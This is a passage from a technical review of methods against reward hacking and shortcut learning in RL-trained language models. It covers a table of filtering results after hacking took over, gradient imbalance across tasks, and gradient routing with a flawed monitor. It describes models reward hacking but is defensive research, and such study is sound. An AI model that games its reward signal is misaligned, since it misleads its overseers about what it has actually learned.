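| Checkpoint before hacking took over | 30.5 | 19.6 |
| Fine-tuning on a random subset | 32.0 | 15.9 |
| Filtering with TRACE | 35.0 | 15.4 |
| Filtering with fingerprints | 37.1 | 23.3 |

Most of the improvement on BigMath, from 5.7% to 37.1%, comes from stopping early, since the checkpoint already scored 30.5%. Filtering with fingerprints beat random selection by 5.1 points and TRACE by 2.1 points, which is about nine of the 440 test questions. The filtered training set supports fingerprints more directly, because 88% of its responses passed the false-hint test, compared with 71% for TRACE.

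The result is clearer on the programming problems, where fine-tuning on a random subset or with TRACE made the model worse than the checkpoint, while fine-tuning with the fingerprints improved it. On the logic problems, where true accuracy is not well defined, ordinary test accuracy rose from 45.6% at the checkpoint to 53.5%.

### Large gradients in reinforcement learning

Gradient size can still show which part of a training mixture has the most influence. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (*Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, 2025) trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on several tasks at once, sampling each task with equal probability. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the squared gradient norm for programming was up to 15 times that for maths. In a mixture of three maths datasets, the squared norm for simple arithmetic was up to 33 times that for the others (about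 5.7 times for the norm itself).

The tasks with the largest gradients did not improve the most. Reward gains on programming were among the smallest, and gains on arithmetic were the smallest in the second half of training. When Wu and colleagues sampled tasks with larger gradients more often, average accuracy fell in five of six comparisons. The absolute advantage roughly predicted gradient size within a task but not between tasks.

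This is the closest parallel to the group totals in image classifiers, although here the groups are tasks and there is no known shortcut. It also leaves the main idea of gradient alignment untested, because sampling large-gradient tasks more often increases the imbalance. Wu and colleagues call for methods that correct the imbalance but do not try one.

A gradient-based method for detecting or correcting shortcut learning might not need a language model's full gradient. *LESSER* ranked arithmetic puzzles by a gradient score from the output layer alone, and this ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with the ranking from the full gradient, so the output layer is a useful but imperfect substitute.

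Another option is to control which parameters a suspicious sample can change, instead of how much weight it gets. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) confines the gradients of flagged samples to a separate set of parameters and removes those parameters after training. This reduced or stopped reward hacking even though the monitor that flagged the samples made systematic errors.
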